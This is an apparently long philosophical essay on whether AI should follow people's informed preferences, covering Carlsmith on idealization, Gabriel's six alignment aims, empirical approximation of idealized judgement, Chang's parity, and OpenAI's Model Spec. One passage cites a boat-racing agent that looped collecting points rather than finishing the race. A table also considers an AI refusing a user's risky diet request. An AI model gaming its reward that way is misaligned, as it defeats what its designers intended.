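The obvious alternative is to let people's actual attitudes determine the procedure. Harriet would like to be free of her sadism, so her idealized self doesn't have it. This is attractive, but it gives her wish to be free of sadism authority over her sadistic desire, even though both are only desires. A person may also favor different procedures in different circumstances. Carlsmith imagines that the kind of inner parliament Bob would set up depends on the weather, his breakfast and the order in which he has read certain books. If we ask Bob which version he really endorses, his answer may depend on the same accidents. Other people have firm views about how to reflect, but would lock in their present beliefs before learning much. If their actual attitudes determine which procedure is right, we have no grounds for saying that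 they chose badly.

It would be circular to reply that such people wouldn't choose that procedure if they were better informed, because this appeals to their idealized attitudes, and we were trying to choose a procedure for idealizing attitudes. Requiring that the person a procedure produces approve of it doesn't help much, because a skilled brainwasher could turn someone into a paperclip maximizer who was grateful for the change. There is also no obvious place to stop checking. Suppose we define a person's values as whatever ten copies of her would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking each step for a further thousand years. We would still have to explain why we didn't choose a hundred copies or a billion years. In practice people stop when they run out of time, but a definition of value needs a better reason for its stopping point.

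A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests moving in small steps, with each slightly improved self approving the next. That seems much safer than deferring to galaxy Joe all at once, and Carlsmith calls it reasonable. But the commenter offers it as a heuristic and expects it to stop being useful once it has fixed the most obvious problems. After that, people would again have to decide which idealizations are best.

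### Hoping that the procedures agree

The choice of procedure would matter little if every sensible one produced the same values. Carlsmith treats this as a real possibility. Perhaps people who read enough end up with similar values whatever order they read the books in, and perhaps further checking eventually stops changing the answer. But he also imagines an idea so seductive that every version of him comes to accept it on the way to full information. Those versions would all agree, and he might still think they had gone wrong. Agreement would therefore settle which values the procedures produce, but it wouldn't show that those values deserved any authority.

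Carlsmith's later writing is no more optimistic about convergence. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), he calls the claim that most people would reach sufficiently similar values on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Agreement between people is a stronger claim than agreement between versions of one person. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), he again says that people may extend their values in different ways, plausibly with no privileged point of consensus. He thinks we may still care about using a particular method because it is "ours", even if it isn't objectively correct.

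The other reply is to tolerate some indeterminacy. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair disqualifies someone. Carlsmith's possible idealized selves may disagree about galaxy Joe's machines, but he expects none of the remotely plausible ones to favour spending his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can say that doing so would be a mistake. He might also think that any world these selves would create is better than the one he would create without further reflection. This seems right and is enough for many practical purposes, but it is less useful for someone who, like Ruth, is choosing between two lives that different idealized selves would each defend.

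Some people conclude that it is rational to bet that different procedures will converge on the same values. If they do, someone who sticks to their present convictions may miss the right answer. If they don't, all outcomes are equally good, so the bet loses nothing. Lukas Gloor, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, objects that the second claim holds only for people whose values are still undefined. Suppose someone has thought hard about a cause and is devoted to it. If she defers to a procedure that leads her to abandon the cause, she has lost something by her present values, even if no other procedure had a better claim. Gloor would let her use a conservative procedure that fills in what she is unsure about and protects the convictions she doesn't want to risk.

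Gloor seems right that the person making the bet has something to lose. The argument treats all outcomes as equal because no procedure ranks them, but that person already ranks them. Confidence still isn't a reliable guide to when someone should stop reflecting, since Alfred may be very confident about Doggo. Gloor sets aside people who are making easily identifiable mistakes, which leaves a hard question about mistakes that are difficult to identify. In reply, Carlsmith agrees that confidence may favour conservatism, but adds that very uncertain people might choose it too, and that it may be reasonable in general.

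### Advisors without a final authority

Carlsmith concludes that idealization can't provide a single authoritative standard of value, at least without strong assumptions about how people's reflection would turn out. In his view, people can still make mistakes in pursuing what they already value, and they can choose how far to defer to various hypothetical versions of themselves.

Carlsmith argues that at some point people have to choose without trying to match a standard. Suppose someone thinks she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then gets full information. When she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in exactly this situation. But what she would do is try to do what she should, so she can repeat this reasoning forever unless she simply decides. Using Ruth Chang's terms, Carlsmith calls her outlook passive, in contrast to an active one on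 which people partly create their values by choosing.

A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. He still finds such selves useful. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives vividly, and if the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He also imagines the ghost copying itself and building a civilization. As the ghosts become stranger, he becomes less confident in their values, and deciding whether to follow them becomes less like discovering something and more like creating it.

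This avoids the endless checking, but it gives up some of what made the view attractive. Idealization was meant to let people be wrong about their values, and Carlsmith says that the choices that create values are "in a sense" infallible. He admits that they don't feel infallible, since someone choosing between the puppies and galaxy Joe's machines would hope not to be making a giant mistake. He doesn't work out how such choices differ from picking at random, beyond noting that they don't leave people indifferent. Another commenter points out that people don't choose their advisors from a neutral position outside all of them. Bob's choice of advisors may also depend on his breakfast. Carlsmith replies that he meant the ghosts only to show how taking responsibility for the decision changes these problems, not to solve them.

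He also leaves room for coherence to have a special role. In 2021 he asked why a person's wish to be coherent should override their other wants rather than count as one among many. He thought there was more to say in favour of giving it priority, but did not develop the case until the 2023 essay, where he makes part of it. Someone who decides both to buy a suit and not to buy it has no policy that anyone could carry out, so Carlsmith treats consistency in this strict sense as unavoidable. Circular preferences are different because Francene can act on hers, though she pays $1 for each trade.

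Circular preferences can still lead to contradictions. In Carlsmith's example, someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. She can choose between two coin tosses, one for apples or pears and the other for oranges or grapes. She prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes, so the first toss looks better. But she also prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so the second looks better too. If only the prizes and their probabilities matter, she has reason to prefer each toss to the other. Carlsmith expects many more such problems for anyone who applies circular preferences to all their decisions, and thinks there are strong arguments against such preferences that don't rely on money pumps. In a sequel, he says that neither money pumps nor a taste for system fully captures what feels alive to him about ethics. The coin tosses give Francene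 a better reason to break her circle than saving $3 does, but they don't settle which city she should put first.

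## Should AI follow the wishes people would have if informed?

Francene can leave her circle of preferences unresolved until she has to book a holiday. If she asks an AI system to book it for her, the system has to act on what she typed, what she meant, what she usually does, or what she would want if she thought it over. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six aims of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He thinks that researchers who want to align AI with human values need to be clear about which one they mean.

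An example that is not in Gabriel's paper shows how the six differ. Mara wants to lose ten kilograms before a wedding she is attending in three weeks, so she asks an AI system for a meal plan of 500 calories a day. She doesn't know that such a severe diet can cause gallstones and disturb her heart rhythm, or that she would soon regain much of the weight.

| What the AI follows | What it does with Mara's request |
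|---|---|
| Instructions: what she tells it to do | Writes the 500-calorie plan |
| Expressed intentions: what she means it to do | Writes a plan to make her slimmer, without tricks such as dehydration that only change the number on the scales |
| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour shows she prefers | Finds that she abandons every diet within days, and suggests her usual dinners |
| Informed preferences: what she would want it to do if she were rational and informed | Predicts that she would drop the plan if she knew the risks, and offers a slower one |
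| Interests: what is objectively best for her | Protects her health by refusing, even if she knows the risks and still wants the plan |
| Values: what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | Warns her and then respects her choice, or refuses, depending on the principles |

### What people say, mean and do

Hardly anyone wants AI to follow instructions literally. Gabriel cites an AI agent that researchers trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game. The agent circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. An agent that followed its designers' intentions would have finished. But following intentions can also go wrong. Mara's intention is clear but rests on a mistake, and some people's intentions are malicious. Gabriel adds that very fast AI systems may have to act before anyone has formed an intention.

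Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their behaviour, which is easier to observe than their intentions, but many different preferences can explain the same behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a formula that AI researchers commonly use to infer preferences from choices. It makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to exp(β × U(*c*)). U(*c*) is the choice's expected utility, a measure of how much the person wants its likely results, and β measures how reliably they choose what they want. When β is 0, they choose at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the option with the highest expected utility.

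Suppose β is 1 and Mara orders pizza rather than salad on 73% of evenings. Those odds, about 2.7 to 1, imply that pizza is worth one unit more to her. If she usually gives in to temptation and regrets it, the formula has counted a weakness as a preference. Her choices would fit equally well if she preferred salad by one unit and β were −1, meaning that she tends to choose what she likes less. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability the same, so researchers can't tell the two explanations apart however many dinners they observe. To do that, they have to make assumptions about how people make mistakes.

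Even if an AI inferred a preference correctly, that would not show that it should satisfy the preference. Gabriel points out that people want things that harm them, and that some want to control or hurt others. People also adapt to deprivation. If Mara has spent years hearing that she must be thin, she may have stopped expecting to eat until she is full, and an AI that learned from her behaviour would treat eating less as her preference.

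### What informed preferences add

Gabriel discusses informed preferences as an aim for AI. Like CEV, this aim applies the idea behind full-information accounts. He says it would avoid many errors caused by missing information and poor reasoning, and might come closer to what people really want. It is appealing in Mara's case because the AI can rely on her own wish to stay well and doesn't have to tell her what to care about.

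Read literally, though, Gabriel's definition is open to the conditional fallacy, because an informed Mara would need no explanations. As with Railton's A+, the AI should ask what the informed Mara would want it to do for the actual Mara.

Gabriel first objects that the AI would have to apply a corrective filter to the preferences it observes, so the approach is no longer purely empirical. Nothing in Mara's record shows what she would choose if she knew about gallstones. Scientists often make testable predictions about unobserved conditions, so that alone isn't a serious problem. It becomes serious if, as Carlsmith argues, equally defensible filters give different results. They would probably agree about Mara, because almost any filter that includes the medical facts would count against the diet, but they might disagree about Ruth, who is choosing between a convent and a secular life.

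Gabriel then raises Hume's point that information can't rule out any end, including harm to oneself or others. An AI that followed Harriet's informed preferences might therefore help her hurt her co-worker. This objection seems decisive when the preferences involve harming others. Railton could allow that a person's good might include repulsive things because he was only describing it, whereas an AI would bring them about.

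The objection is weaker for self-harm. If Mara knew all the risks and still wanted the diet, a defender of the full-information account could say that the diet might be good for her. To call it self-harm anyway, Gabriel needs a view of her interests that doesn't depend on what she would want if informed.

A richer idea of reason might rule out bad ends. Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen all held, in different forms, that a rational person must also choose ends worth pursuing. Gabriel replies that some philosophers deny that reason applies to ends, and that the rest disagree about which ends it requires. He would rather give AI an aim that people dispute less.

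### From one user to fair principles

Gabriel finds interests more promising. Most people agree that health, nutrition, education, autonomy and relationships are part of a good life, and he proposes that AI should not act against human interests, as a rough limit on what is acceptable. But the list includes both Mara's health and her autonomy without ranking them. Interests also don't settle what people may do to others. Stealing may be in someone's interest, and a society might avoid violence by punishing an innocent scapegoat. Anyone who relies on interests must also decide whether future people and animals count.

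Gabriel therefore favours values, meaning moral principles that can combine the other aims. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else, so it would probably let Mara have her plan. A community that put more weight on caring for one another might want the AI to refuse. So somebody has to choose the principles, and Gabriel asks who has the right to choose them.

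Gabriel doesn't think that finding the true moral theory would settle which values AI should follow. Each of the leading theories either leaves too much open or has implications that are hard to accept. Even someone who found the truth probably couldn't convince everyone else, because, as Rawls argued, reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building one doctrine into powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it. A parliamentary model that weights moral theories by their probability has the same problem, since people would dispute the weights. Gabriel looks instead for fair principles that people can endorse without first agreeing about morality, and he considers three ways to find them.

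One route is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people base on the sacredness of life and others on a contract between citizens and the state. Rights to goods such as health care would give AI more guidance than the widely supported rights against violence, which rule out only certain actions, but they have less support. Gabriel also considers codes of AI ethics. A 2019 review of 84 codes found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but deep disagreement about what they meant. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and Africa and South America had little representation. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature.

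Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects them to choose safe AI, to value opportunities for human control, and perhaps to insist that AI benefit the worst-off most. The veil is also an idealization, though it removes information where a full-information account adds it. Gabriel objects that informed preferences need a filter, so he has to defend the veil as a filter too. He can at least say that its purpose is to stop people from choosing rules that favour themselves, which is easier to justify than a claim to know what someone really wants.

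The remaining route, social choice, combines people's views by a fair rule. Gabriel notes that individual preferences are often inconsistent, but aggregation can fail even when they aren't. The three ways of repairing Francene's circle gave three coherent rankings. Suppose three people each hold a different one and vote on two cities at a time. New York beats San Francisco, San Francisco beats Los Angeles, and Los Angeles beats New York, each by two votes to one. The group's preferences form Francene's original circle, although no member's do. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

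All three routes address disagreement between people. They also allow informed preferences to be part of the answer, since people with different moral views might agree that AI should follow a user's informed wishes in matters that affect only that user.

### Can researchers measure informed judgements?

Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, reply that Gabriel dismisses idealized preferences too quickly. They combine a theory of idealized observers with an empirical method for approximating what those observers would prefer. They had already developed a similar method in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), which is about who should receive a kidney when there are too few.

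The researchers begin by asking the public and medical staff which features of patients should and should not matter. In early surveys, almost all participants said that urgency and the likely success of the transplant should matter, and the vast majority said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. They disagreed about criminal records and dependent children. The researchers edit the list and check it with new participants. They then describe pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as an older patient with children and a younger one without, and ask who should get the kidney. Participants can also choose to flip a coin, which shows which differences they consider too small to matter. The researchers train a machine-learning model on these answers to predict each participant's judgements.

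The next step is to correct the model. The researchers would measure the effect of ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and seeing whether their answers change. They would look for confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine features and checking whether one feature suddenly gains weight in the longer descriptions. They would reduce bias by hiding features such as race, though a postcode can still reveal it. A surgeon woken at 3 a.m. could then compare her choice with the model's prediction of what she would say if she were informed, clear-headed and impartial. If they differed, she would have a reason to reconsider, but she would still make the decision.

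This is a good answer to Gabriel's complaint about the filter. The corrections rest on experiments, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that the corrections apply people's own standards, since almost everyone agrees that ignorance, confusion and bias distort judgement. They also treat the model's verdict only as evidence of what is right, so it can be useful without being perfect. But they had not tested all the corrections, and they admit that confusion can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to context. Someone who gives age more weight when the description is longer may be overwhelmed, or may have noticed that age matters more given the other facts.

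The method answers Hume less directly. It requires judgements to be impartial as well as informed, which would probably exclude Harriet's wish to see her co-worker suffer. But impartiality is a moral requirement, so this added value excludes her wish and the information plays no part. Impartiality suits a surgeon choosing between patients better than it suits Mara, who may reasonably care more about her own body and evening than a stranger would.

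### Preferences as evidence, and choices that people must make

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI should aim to satisfy preferences at all. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a preference is better understood as evidence of those values. Mara's request suggests that she cares about how she looks at the wedding, and perhaps about what her family will say. An AI that looked no further than the request could only grant or refuse it, but one that understood these concerns could suggest other ways to help. Citing Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, says that most AI in wide use is still built on the assumption that following preferences amounts to following values.

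Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, which everyone with a stake in them should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, and other systems should meet other standards. Gabriel had already moved in this direction in a 2023 paper with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which they cite. A role gives much clearer guidance than "human values", since dietitians already have standards for requests like Mara's. The proposal doesn't entirely avoid idealization, though. Misinformed negotiators may agree on bad standards, and if the standards are instead those that people *would* accept if informed, the proposal faces the same questions about informed selves.

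Carlsmith borrowed the distinction between active and passive outlooks from Ruth Chang, who thinks that some choices have no answer for an AI to predict. In *Hard Choices*, she argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. If Ruth's two lives were exactly equal, a slightly more comfortable bed in the convent would make the convent better. It seems absurd that a bed could settle the choice, yet the lives still seem comparable. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says that ethics, law and economics wrongly assume that "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only possibilities.

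She says the same of AI design. In *The Parity Model*, Oxford's Faculty of Law describes a research project she leads on how machines should handle difficult choices. She proposes that AI should recognize hard cases and return them to people. A person can then commit to one option, and on Chang's view this commitment can give that person a reason they didn't have before. If that is right, an AI that correctly predicted Ruth's choice still couldn't make it for her, because the reason would not exist until she committed.

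This sets a limit on informed preferences that more data can't remove, but only for some choices. Mara needs facts, and an AI would fail her if it treated her request as a hard choice and handed it back. The AI therefore has to distinguish missing information from parity, which may be difficult when a choice involves both. Philosophers also dispute whether parity exists, and some explain the same cases as vagueness in the word "better". Those who do could still accept Chang's practical advice, since an AI would have no better claim than Ruth to settle a vague case.

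OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, takes a position between following people's instructions and acting on their values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The Spec tells a model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, but a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". So a model should tell Mara about the risks and help her think them over, but it shouldn't act as if she had already changed her mind.
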